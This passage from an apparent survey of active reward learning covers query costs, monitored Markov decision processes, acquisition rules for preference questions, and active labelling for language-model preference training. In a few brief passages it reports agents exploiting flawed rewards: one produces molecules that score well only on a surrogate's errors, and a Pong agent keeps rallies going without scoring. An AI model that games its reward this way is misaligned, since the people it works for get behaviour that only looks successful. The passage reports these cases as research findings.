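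In tests on bandits with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the method never quite beat the best competing method, but it performed more consistently across the two costs. In a test with six arms, it had slightly lower regret than a stopping time fixed in advance, and its results depended much less on the choice of setting.

For problems with states, they tried two approaches. One queries every action the first N times the agent takes it and chooses N by simulation. The agent draws plausible environments from its current beliefs, plays them out under several values of N and keeps the best. The other estimates a separate number of queries for each action in each state:

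N = k × episodes remaining × value of information / c

The value of information here is how much more an agent would earn per episode if it knew that reward exactly, and k is again a setting. If knowing a reward would add 0.02 per episode, 1,000 episodes remain, c is 2 and k is 1, the agent queries that reward ten times.

Neither approach was better on every task. On a ten-step path with a fork near the end, the value-of-information rule did better because it didn't pay for queries in states the agent couldn't avoid. On a ten-state chain with a reward only at the far end, the rule earned more reward than the simulation method but finished behind it once query costs were subtracted. When queries on the chain were expensive, an agent that never queried did remarkably well, probably because the task was hard and the agent's initial beliefs were optimistic. Krueger and colleagues describe the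 results as preliminary, and their agents already knew how actions lead from one state to another.

### Planning to use the answer

Schulze and Evans plan ahead more systematically by treating the agent's beliefs as part of the state. The agent's beliefs about rewards change only when it pays to observe one. The best plan in this enlarged problem balances the cost of a query against everything the agent could later do with the answer. The problem is too large to solve exactly, so they estimate values with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and spends more simulations on the promising ones.

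An existing method of this kind, BAMCP, almost never queried. Its simulations finished with a simple policy that did not use what a simulated query had revealed, so querying seemed to have a cost and no benefit. Because the agent then made no real queries, the simple policy, which learned only from real observations, never improved.

Schulze and Evans's BAMCP++ changes BAMCP in two ways. The policy that completes each simulation learns from the simulated rewards, so it can exploit a lucky discovery. The search also averages several simulations before deciding which branches to explore, so one unlucky outcome doesn't rule out a query.

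On a two-armed bandit whose arms gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 20% and 80%, and with a query cost c of 0.5, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible score minus the cost of three queries when it had more than about 15 rounds. BAMCP scored closer to random play. With 15 rounds, BAMCP++ still wrongly rated the first query as a mistake after 100,000 simulations, because a query in such a short problem is worth its cost only if the agent then plays almost perfectly.

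The next table compares its average total return with those of two simpler rules, each combined with Q-learning. The reward in fork problems is at most 1 per episode, and c is 0.5 throughout.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First N visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork (size 4), 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork (size 4), 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
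| Early Fork (size 5), 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork (size 5), 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random problems and the shorter forks, but querying the first N visits did better on the longer forks. The last row requires planning over 250 steps with the same number of simulations as before, so the search covered a much smaller share of the possible futures. A longer run also gives an agent more time to recover the cost of indiscriminate queries.

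The simple rule's success depends partly on the choice of problems. All the rewards were 0 or 1, which limits how noisy they can be, and the researchers had tuned N on similar problems. If some rewards were far noisier than others, no single N would suit them all.

### When the agent must act to see its reward

So far, paying c has always revealed the reward. A household robot can't count on that, because its owner may be out or a sensor may be broken. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) study a more general setting, the monitored Markov decision process, in which a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own states, such as whether a camera is on, and its own costs. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, but a request for feedback can fail. Researchers usually assume that the monitor is truthful, so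 the agent sees either the real reward or nothing. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which one dedicated action always reveals the reward.

Parisi and colleagues use a corridor to show how optimism fails here. The corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts near the left end and can see a coin's value only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button.

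An optimistic agent begins by assuming that both coins are equally valuable. Pressing the button would only lower the high return it already expects, so it skips the button and walks to the nearer coin. It receives the small reward but doesn't see it, so its estimate stays high and it makes the same choice forever. More frequent visible rewards don't fix this. If every empty cell gave a visible penalty, the agent would have even more reason to end the episode at the nearest coin.

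Their solution separates exploration from estimated reward. The agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often and computes

log(total steps so far) / number of times it has tried that combination

If the ratio is above a threshold, the agent goes and tries the combination; otherwise it follows its current best policy. After 10,000 steps the logarithm is 9.2, so with a threshold of 1 the agent explores until it has tried every combination at least ten times. It therefore presses the button even though pressing looks like a loss. Exploration becomes rarer over time because the logarithm grows slowly. The policy converges to the best one if every reward is visible under some circumstances.

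### Rewards that stay hidden

Some rewards may never be visible. Suppose a door leads to either a snake or a treasure, and the agent can never see which. An optimistic agent would keep going through the door forever, because no amount of exploration would resolve its uncertainty.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal in such cases as the policy that does best if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. Under this definition, the agent should avoid the door, even though it may be giving up a treasure. But if the agent assumes the worst too early, it would also avoid rewards that are merely hard to see.

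Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, it is optimistic about rewards it has seen at least once and assumes the worst about the rest. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and tries to see rewards that it has never seen. After n failed attempts, it calculates the highest chance of success that is still plausible:

highest plausible chance = 1 − exp(−b/n)

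The constant b sets the level of confidence. With b = 3, the chance is 26% after ten failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually stops seeking a reward that never appears. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first upper bound on learning time in this setting. If the agent sees the hardest-to-observe of the observable rewards with probability rho, the number of steps on which it acts badly is at most proportional to 1/rho, other things being equal. They show for a simpler bandit problem that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

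One test used a small grid with a treasure worth 1, a snake that carried a penalty of 10 and several cells whose rewards were permanently hidden. The new algorithm learned to avoid the hidden cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. Giving it the monitor's rules in advance cut the steps it needed by 30%. The earlier method from Parisi and colleagues kept entering the hidden cells. Across 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm did better on 43 and equally well on five.

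The comparison on the grid partly reflects what each method initially assumed about unseen rewards. The hidden cells gave a reward of −10, the lowest possible, so assuming the worst happened to be correct. The earlier method started with random estimates for unseen rewards, and Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also eventually reach the cautious policy if those estimates started low. They tuned their own method's settings by hand for each problem.

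### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

Both methods count visits to individual states, which is impossible in large problems. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the counts with neural networks and tested them on a plant-watering robot in a simulation with more than 10^21 states. The robot receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for a wet plant and −0.2 for the floor.

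In the first test, the robot could pay 0.2 per step to see its rewards. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero learned to ask for monitoring all the time, while one that left them out of its training asked whenever it watered a plant. A third robot trained a reward model on the rewards it had seen and used the model's predictions at every step. It quickly stopped asking and performed close to the best possible policy.

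In the second test, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. An algorithm that treats every state separately could never learn what to do on the right. The reward model generalized from the left half because plants look alike on both sides, and the robot watered plants about equally well in both halves.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half, where watering one gave a reward of −1. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants. It had never observed a reward for watering a cactus, and the network predicted that reward incorrectly. Visible rewards in one place therefore help predict hidden rewards elsewhere only if the network accounts for the differences that affect reward.

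As a remedy, they trained an ensemble of 500 reward models. At each update, the algorithm draws ten of them and improves the policy's average score under either the one or the five that rate it lowest. In a final test with unfamiliar plants, the robot watered one type about four times per episode with an ordinary reward model. The cautious versions watered it about a fifth as often and watered familiar plants at least as often as before. But by then the robot had already seen rewards for watering cacti on the left, so the test doesn't show whether caution would have prevented the original mistake.

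### Replacing a slow calculation

Sometimes the designer can write down the reward exactly, but computing it takes too long to do often. In *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reduce drag on an aircraft wing by adjusting where air blows out of or into its surface. The reward is the reduction in drag, and each airflow simulation takes two to three minutes. Training used about 9 million rewards, which would have taken more than 40 years to simulate one after another.

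The reward instead came from a surrogate, a network trained to predict the result of the simulation. The software periodically selected some of the designs the agent had recently visited, ran the real simulation on them and retrained the surrogate. About 3,000 simulations were enough, or roughly five days of computing.

Updating the surrogate matters because the agent moves away from the designs in the initial data. Without updates, the agent improved the wing only slightly. In a test that rewarded molecules for resembling drugs, an agent with a fixed surrogate learned to exploit the surrogate's errors and produced molecules with high predicted scores but poor real scores. With updates, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the real reward. In another task, the agent could make only five changes to an existing molecule, so it stayed close to the initial data, and the fixed surrogate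 worked just as well as the updated one.

Eberhard and colleagues report speed-ups of about 50 for designing molecules from scratch, 6.25 for modifying existing ones and 3,000 for the wing. These figures are the number of predicted rewards divided by the number of real ones, not measured running times, so they leave out the time spent training the networks. For the molecules, the count of about 4,000 real calculations matches the number added during training, so it appears to exclude the labels for the initial set of about 134,000 molecules. If the developer had to compute those labels first, the advantage would be much smaller.

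The method also doesn't judge whether each calculation is worth running. The developer decides in advance how many to run, and the software chooses the molecules for which the predictions of three surrogate models differ most. Eberhard and colleagues found that this worked best among the selection rules they tried. They also found that choosing visited states at random can work well in some applications, as long as new labels are added for the states the agent reaches as it learns.

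## Choosing which questions to ask about the reward

A developer who has paid for a few thousand human answers still has to choose which questions to ask, because the coding assistant can produce millions of pairs of programs to compare. An acquisition rule decides which query to make next, and it can have one of three aims:

- Uncertainty sampling looks for the answer that is hardest to predict.
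- A mutual-information rule looks for the answer that should reveal most about the reward.
- A policy-directed rule looks for the answer that should reveal most about which policy is best.

### Unpredictable answers and informative answers

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. A 50–50 question has an entropy of 1 bit and a question with a certain answer has none. The epistemic part of that entropy is the information that the answer would give about the reward:

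information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each model's own prediction

The table applies both measures to four pairs of programs, where each plausible reward model gives a probability that the rater picks program A.

| What the plausible models predict | Entropy of the answer | Information about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| All predict 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Half predict 90%, half predict 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |
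| Half predict 51%, half predict 49% | 1.00 bit | 0.0003 bits |
| Half predict 99%, half predict 50% | 0.82 bits | 0.28 bits |

In the first row, every model predicts that raters will split evenly, so neither answer favours one model over another. In the second row, an answer of A raises the combined weight of the models that predicted it from 50% to 90%. Uncertainty sampling treats these two pairs as equally good and ranks the fourth pair last, although the answer to the fourth pair reveals far more than the answer to the first or third.

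Some rules count votes instead. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) tests a score of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of models that favour A, alongside an information-gain rule. The vote score is as high for the third pair as for the second, because it doesn't depend on how confident each model is. With an ensemble of three, the score can take only two values, because the votes must split 3–0 or 2–1.

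### Questions that people can answer

The question that an acquisition rule scores highest can be almost impossible for a person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range if the user could tell the two speeds apart.

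The rule behind that question is volume removal. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used it to learn how people want a car to drive. The software keeps a distribution over possible reward functions and chooses the two trajectories whose comparison should eliminate the largest share of it. In a driving simulation, this learned the reward faster than methods without active queries. For two options, the expected volume removed is 2p(1 − p), where p is now the average predicted probability that the person chooses the first option. The formula depends only on that average, so it ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does.

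Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible volume removal score, even though comparing them is useless. They conclude that the method works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck on some other pair first.

A mutual-information rule avoids the problem by subtracting the user's own uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the user's reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from an ideal speed, and the user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second yields about 0.007 bits of information, because the user picks the better option only 55% of the time. Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 divides the range at the same point, and volume removal gives both questions the same score, but the second yields about 0.74 bits.

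Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people, with 15 participants in two simulations and 12 watching a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced them. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those answers. In tests with simulated users, learning was faster with mutual information than with volume removal, and an "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers under both rules.

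The researchers also derive a rule to stop asking when no question's expected information exceeds its cost. To use it, the developer has to express the time a person spends answering in bits. Looking one query ahead is safer here than in the bandit example, since a fixed list of questions never yields more information than the sum of what each would yield alone. But the proof applies only when the questions are fixed in advance, whereas a real system chooses later questions after seeing earlier answers.

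The calculation is accurate only if its model of how people answer is accurate. If tired users start to answer at random, the calculation will overestimate how much their answers reveal about the reward.

### Why disagreement queries gave mixed results

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare clips one to two seconds long. Their software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used an ensemble of three reward models to predict which clip a person would prefer in each pair, and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

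To test this rule, they replaced it with random selection, using 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. The disagreement rule made performance worse in some tasks. They called it a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of their information instead.

The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. One agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

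The master's dissertation *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) investigated why the results were mixed. On CartPole, none of four acquisition rules clearly beat random selection, and changing how the software estimated uncertainty did not help. The task needed only about 30 labels, so training was nearly over before the ensemble could give useful estimates.

Clarke then filled half the pool of candidate questions with copies of a single pair. Random selection wasted labels on the copies and so needed more labels to solve the task, while the mutual-information rule did about as well as before. This suggests that the uncertainty estimates were good enough to avoid obvious repetition, even though they gave no advantage in the ordinary task.

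Active selection did help in a small grid with a goal and a lava cell. Under a random policy, about 95% of clips earned nothing and only about 1% reached the goal, so random selection rarely found an informative comparison. Mutual information and a disagreement rule both needed fewer labels than random selection. A form of uncertainty sampling did worse than the disagreement rule, which surprised Clarke, probably because about 90% of random pairs contain two clips that earned nothing. A good reward model predicts 50% for such a tie, so uncertainty sampling selects these pairs even though labeling them adds little information. The grid results come from only three random seeds.

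Questions selected together can also provide overlapping information. Suppose a rule picks ten near-copies of the pair on which half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%. Each answer alone would provide 0.53 bits, but all ten together can provide at most 1 bit, because they only help determine which half of the models is right. On CartPole, the mutual-information rule needed more labels when it chose ten pairs at a time than when it chose one.

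The pool can also be too small, since an acquisition rule can only select questions from the pool. If one pair in 1,000 is informative, a random pool of 100 pairs has only about a 10% chance of containing an informative pair.

Other experiments fit this account. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compared ensemble disagreement with random selection on a simulated running robot, starting from 25, 50 or 100 random labels. Disagreement worked better in all three cases, most clearly with 50 labels. The researchers suggest that 25 labels were too few to train a useful ensemble and 100 were nearly enough to learn the reward without active selection. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), disagreement helped a robot arm learn some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

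### Asking about the best attempts

Even a perfect mutual-information rule can select questions about behaviour that no good policy would produce. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) avoided many such questions by asking about attempts that might be the best so far. In its robotics experiment, a five-fingered hand learned to pick up a box filled with metal bars. A person rated grasps from −1,000 to 1,000, and a Gaussian process, a model that returns both a mean and a standard deviation, predicted the rating from the forces at the fingertips.

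After every 15 attempts, the software nominated the attempt most likely to beat the best rating so far. For a grasp with predicted mean m and standard deviation s, that probability is roughly

Phi((m − best rating) / s)

Suppose the best rating is 500. A grasp predicted at 450 ± 100 has a 31% chance of beating it, while one predicted at 0 ± 200 has a 0.6% chance. The rule nominates the first grasp, although the second grasp's reward is more uncertain.

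The robot then repeated the grasp for the person to rate, but only if s was more than three times the estimated noise in the person's ratings. Below that threshold, a new rating would mostly measure the person's inconsistency. If the top-ranked attempt already had a rating, the robot continued training without asking for a new one.

The hand learned a good grasp in all three trials of 150 attempts each, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The last trial needed more because a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts. The robot had to find a different grip, which produced forces unlike any that the person had rated, so the uncertainty rose and the software requested more ratings. Daniel and colleagues also reused the reward model from the first trial to teach the hand to grasp a pestle, with no new ratings. The method depends on having a few well-chosen measurements that determine the reward, such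 as fingertip forces, and nobody has a similarly short list of measurements that determine the quality of a program.

### Asking which policy is best

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues proposed an acquisition rule that selects questions by how much they help in choosing a policy. In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It has time for only four moves, which leaves two plausible routes. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one passes the apple and the other the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, not all four foods.

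This differs from learning the reward. Suppose the robot's estimates of the four rewards are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 for the cherry and the pear and 1 for the apple and the corn. A robot that chooses questions by mutual information would ask about the cherry or the pear first. But the difference between the routes' returns is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. An exact answer about the cherry or the pear leaves that variance at 2, while an exact answer about the apple cuts it to 1. A question about the pear would help only if people's taste for pears predicted their taste for apples or corn.

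The algorithm, information-directed reward learning, repeats four steps:

1. Draw several plausible reward functions from the current beliefs and train a policy on each. These are the candidates for the best policy.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Choose the query whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
4. Ask it, update the beliefs and, at intervals, the candidates.

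After the last question, the agent trains on the average of the reward functions that are still plausible. The algorithm compares returns rather than which policy is best, because which of two policies is better matters little if their returns are almost the same.

The clearest results came from simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, Lindner and colleagues measured how far each policy fell short of one trained on the true reward.

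| Acquisition rule | Shortfall, swimming robot | Shortfall, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best rating | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information-directed, candidates trained once | 7.6 | 12 |
| Information-directed, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions to learn as much as possible about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. The information-directed rule first selected clips near the start, then clips farther along as the policy improved. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. Each run took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the other rules.

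A larger test used neural networks, 1,400 comparisons and eight standard control tasks. To save time, the software kept three candidate policies throughout training instead of starting new ones. On average, the method learned faster than random selection or mutual information, but results varied by task. It was clearly better on a hopping robot, similar on a walking one and worse than random selection on a running one. The method also took about four times as long to run.

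All the feedback was simulated. The rule can compare only its candidate policies, and the reward model it produces may not suit a new environment. For example, if someone removed a wall and the robot could reach the pear, it would not have learned the pear's reward.

### Seeking out uncertain behaviour

An acquisition rule that selects from recorded clips can't ask about behaviour that the agent never tries. An exploration bonus changes what the agent does. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm on

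training reward = mean of three reward models + w × their standard deviation

The agent receives a bonus for visiting states where the reward models disagree, whereas developers penalise such disagreement to limit overoptimisation. The bonus's weight w starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training, so the agent first visits these states, which gives the teacher something new to label, and later concentrates on the predicted reward.

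The bonus raised the final success rate or left it unchanged on every task. With 500 comparisons, the arm learned to close a door in 80% of attempts without the bonus and 100% with it. With 1,000, it reached 100% either way. However, each figure is an average over five runs, and the 80% has a standard deviation of 40 points, which four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. The difference may be due to a single run. More convincingly, the bonus sped up learning on every task, and by more than bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states did.

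The teacher in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake. With human raters, noisy labels could also make the reward models disagree. The bonus would then draw the agent towards behaviour where more labels may reduce the disagreement only slowly.

### A guarantee, and what it assumes

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2022), Kong and Yang proved that, under certain conditions, an agent is guaranteed to learn a good policy from few answers from a teacher. The agent first explores without any reward. It then picks a list of actions to ask about, and the teacher labels each one good or bad.

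To build the list, the software considers all models of the teacher that nearly agree on the actions already chosen, and adds the action on which two such models could differ most. This calculation doesn't use the teacher's answers, so the teacher can label the whole list in one sitting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

H × d² / Delta²

H is the number of steps in an episode, and d measures the complexity of the family of teacher models. For a linear model, d is roughly the number of features. Delta is the teacher's margin, which is 0.3 for a teacher who labels each action correctly at least 80% of the time. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions.

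The bound doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy must be. The intended reward of every action is either 0 or 1, so once the software has classified the actions correctly, its reward is exact. A better policy then requires more exploration but no more questions. The bound also doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The intended reward is binary.
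- The family of models includes one that describes the teacher exactly.
- The teacher is more likely right than wrong on every action, by at least Delta.
- The environment has either a limited number of states or a particular linear structure.
- Exploration costs nothing compared with asking questions.

The third assumption rules out toss-ups, where Delta is zero, and systematic errors. If a teacher usually approves of the lookup table that passes the Fibonacci tests, the algorithm will learn that the table is good.

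In a small simulation, Kong and Yang's method needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best policy, while passive learning needed about 200. The bound is much looser. With 20 steps, 10 features and a Delta of 0.3, the expression comes to about 22,000, so it is more useful for predicting how the number of questions grows than for deciding how many to ask.

### Control and robotics since 2025

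Recent work often combines choosing questions with other parts of training. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) draws random pairs of clips and asks a person only about pairs on which an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. It keeps drawing until the batch is full, so it is less likely to miss a rare but informative pair than a method that selects from a pool of fixed size.

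*UBP2* (June 2026) uses uncertainty to decide both what the agent should try and what to ask. Its planner favours trajectories with a high predicted return or high uncertainty about the reward, the environment's behaviour or the value of later states. Its acquisition rule then selects pairs of clips with high predicted rewards on which the reward models disagree, an aim close to that of Daniel and colleagues. The method succeeded earlier than the alternatives on most tasks, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of better questions from that of better exploration.

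*LEMUR* (July 2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers with different priorities, isolates the effect of question choice by comparing random selection with a rule that picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. The rule brought only a modest gain. Clip length mattered much more, because a longer clip shows the teacher more behaviour per question. The test covered only uncertainty sampling, so a mutual-information or policy-directed rule might have gained more.

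Longer clips also take people longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time just to understand a short clip, but that beyond a certain length the judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. The team therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time was already roughly proportional to length. A developer who pays raters by the hour should compare acquisition rules and clip lengths by the rater time they use, because the same number of questions can take very different amounts of time to answer.

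## Whether chosen labels beat random ones for language models

The case for choosing which responses to label when training a language model rests on four premises:

- Labels make up a large share of the cost of training on preferences.
- Developers can measure where a reward model is uncertain.
- Labels on uncertain pairs teach the model more than labels on other pairs.
- A better reward model leads to a better policy.

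Random labelling doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. It takes almost no computation and samples from the whole pool of responses, so an acquisition rule is worth using only if it improves on random labelling by enough to justify the extra computation.

### A negative result from 2022

Human labels take a lot of work to collect. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. It also describes an earlier project in which 60,000 comparisons produced a model that just copied the opening sentences of each article, apparently because hurried raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If a few thousand well-chosen comparisons were enough, raters could spend more time on each.

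Gleave and Irving tested three rules for choosing which comparisons to label, and none significantly beat random selection over five training runs. They used a 417-million-parameter reward model and a pool of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that people had already labelled. Their software repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that the rule ranked highest, until it had 4,096 labels. One rule chose the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50–50, another chose the one on which an ensemble's predictions varied most, and the third used Thompson sampling.

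The fault could have been in the rules, the uncertainty estimates or the pool, where all the comparisons might have been equally informative. To check the estimates, the researchers trained a model on all the labels, treated its probabilities as the truth and used it to generate new labels for an ensemble. They could then measure the ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between that error and the disagreement among the ensemble's members was at most 0.36, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in the ranking of errors. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but it measured epistemic uncertainty badly.

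Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network. They also proposed a trade-off in which staying close to the pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed for fine-tuning but keeps the members alike. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that shared pretraining limits the diversity of reward models.

The rule that chose pairs with predictions near 50–50 probably also had the usual weakness of uncertainty sampling, favouring pairs on which the raters themselves are close to guessing.

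Experiments that choose from existing pairs may understate the benefit of active labelling, since a pair generated for the purpose could be more informative than any in the pool. Two papers from 2024 generated responses during training and reported better results. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla et al.) used double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward functions and compares the response that each ranks highest. It reported strong performance with far fewer queries than passive selection needed. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew et al.) chose prompts and pairs using the policy's own probabilities, and reported faster learning and a better final model. In 2026, researchers tested versions of both selection rules on newer models and got much less encouraging results.

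### Choosing pairs from 30 models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, March 2026) compared more acquisition rules than any earlier study. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each wrote a response. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model, a design that *RewardUQ* also tested, gave each response a score and an uncertainty. The acquisition rule being tested then picked two of the 30 responses, and a judge model rated both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average became the preferred one. After every 64 prompts, the software retrained the ensemble on the labels collected so far.

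The rules use the scores differently. Suppose program A scores 3 ± 0.5, B scores 0 ± 0.5 and C scores 1 ± 2.

| Pair | Range of the score gap | Probability that the judge prefers the first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 to 4 | 88% to 98% |
| A and C | −0.5 to 4.5 | 38% to 99% |
| C and B | −1.5 to 3.5 | 18% to 97% |

The InfoMax rule selects the pair with the widest range of probabilities, which is C and B. DeltaUCB, one of the paper's two new rules, selects the pair whose range has the highest upper end, which is A and C. The other new rule, double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws two plausible reward functions and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other.

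The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and averaged its scores on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. Separately, they trained a new reward model on the same labels and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model.

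| Rule | Average rating, preferred and rejected | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52, 3.56 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | 3.67, 3.16 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two likely winners) | 4.86, 4.58 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB (a safe winner and its closest rival) | 4.86, 4.68 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS (likely best and likely worst) | 4.75, 1.97 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
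| DeltaUCB (largest plausible gap) | 4.71, 2.11 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 4.93, 1.61 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 4.55, 2.92 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

For training a policy, the three older active rules did worse than random pairs, while the two rules that selected pairs with a large gap gained more than twice as much as random pairs. With only 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, these two rules also beat random selection using all 60,000, which is the basis for the paper's figure of one-sixth of the data.

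The comparison somewhat favours the active rules, because Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each and kept the one that scored best, while random selection had nothing to tune. But in five further runs, DRTS and DeltaUCB still gained 11.4 and 10.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, also contributes much of the averages. Without it, random pairs gain 3.6 points, DRTS 8.3, DeltaUCB 6.7, and the three older rules between 1.3 and 1.9, so the order of the groups is the same.

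### Why uncertain pairs taught the policy so little

The ratings in the table explain most of this. InfoMax mostly selected responses from small, old models, because large models reliably got near-perfect ratings while small models' ratings were erratic. The preferred responses in its pairs had an average rating of 3.67, below the average of 4.04 for all responses in random pairs. DPO makes preferred responses more likely, so under InfoMax it often trained the policy to imitate mediocre answers.

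Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB have the opposite problem. They are designed to find the best response with as few bad choices as possible, and they did find excellent responses, but compared them with others that were also excellent. A gap of 0.2 or 0.3 on a five-point scale gives DPO little to learn from, and the judge is more likely to choose wrongly between two such answers.

A large gap doesn't fully explain the benefit, since judging all 30 responses and taking the extremes produced the largest gap but not the largest gain. The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that use different losses, models gained 12.3 and 16.6 points from random pairs and 15.8 and 18.1 from DRTS pairs. The advantage of DRTS was therefore 3.5 points under IPO and 1.5 under SimPO, compared with 8.1 under DPO. Repeated SimPO runs on the same data also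 varied by about 1.5 points, so the SimPO advantage may be noise. InfoMax did badly with all three algorithms. Under IPO, the model trained on its pairs went from solving 76% of grade-school mathematics problems to solving almost none.

### Labels for a reward model and labels for a policy

Random pairs were much harder to beat for reward modelling. Averaged over four collections of prompts, reward models trained on random pairs gained 28.3 points, compared with 28.7 for InfoMax, 30.6 for DRTS and 31.9 for DeltaUCB. On the largest collection, random pairs beat DRTS. These small leads may depend on tuning. In the five further runs on the original prompts, which probably used the settings tuned for training policies, reward models trained on DRTS and DeltaUCB pairs gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as random pairs.

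Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a reward model needs varied training pairs more than pairs with large gaps, because it has to rank all sorts of responses, including close ones. Random pairs provide this variety. Always preferring Qwen3 32B to Qwen3 0.6B gave the best policy under DPO without using any labels, but by far the worst reward model. With so little variety, a reward model can do well on its training pairs just by recognising which model wrote each response.

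InfoMax's labels were slightly better than random ones for reward modelling but clearly worse for DPO. This is evidence against assuming that labels that improve a reward model also improve a policy. It doesn't directly test the fourth premise, because DPO didn't use the reward models trained on either set of labels. A direct test would use reinforcement learning to train a policy against each reward model.

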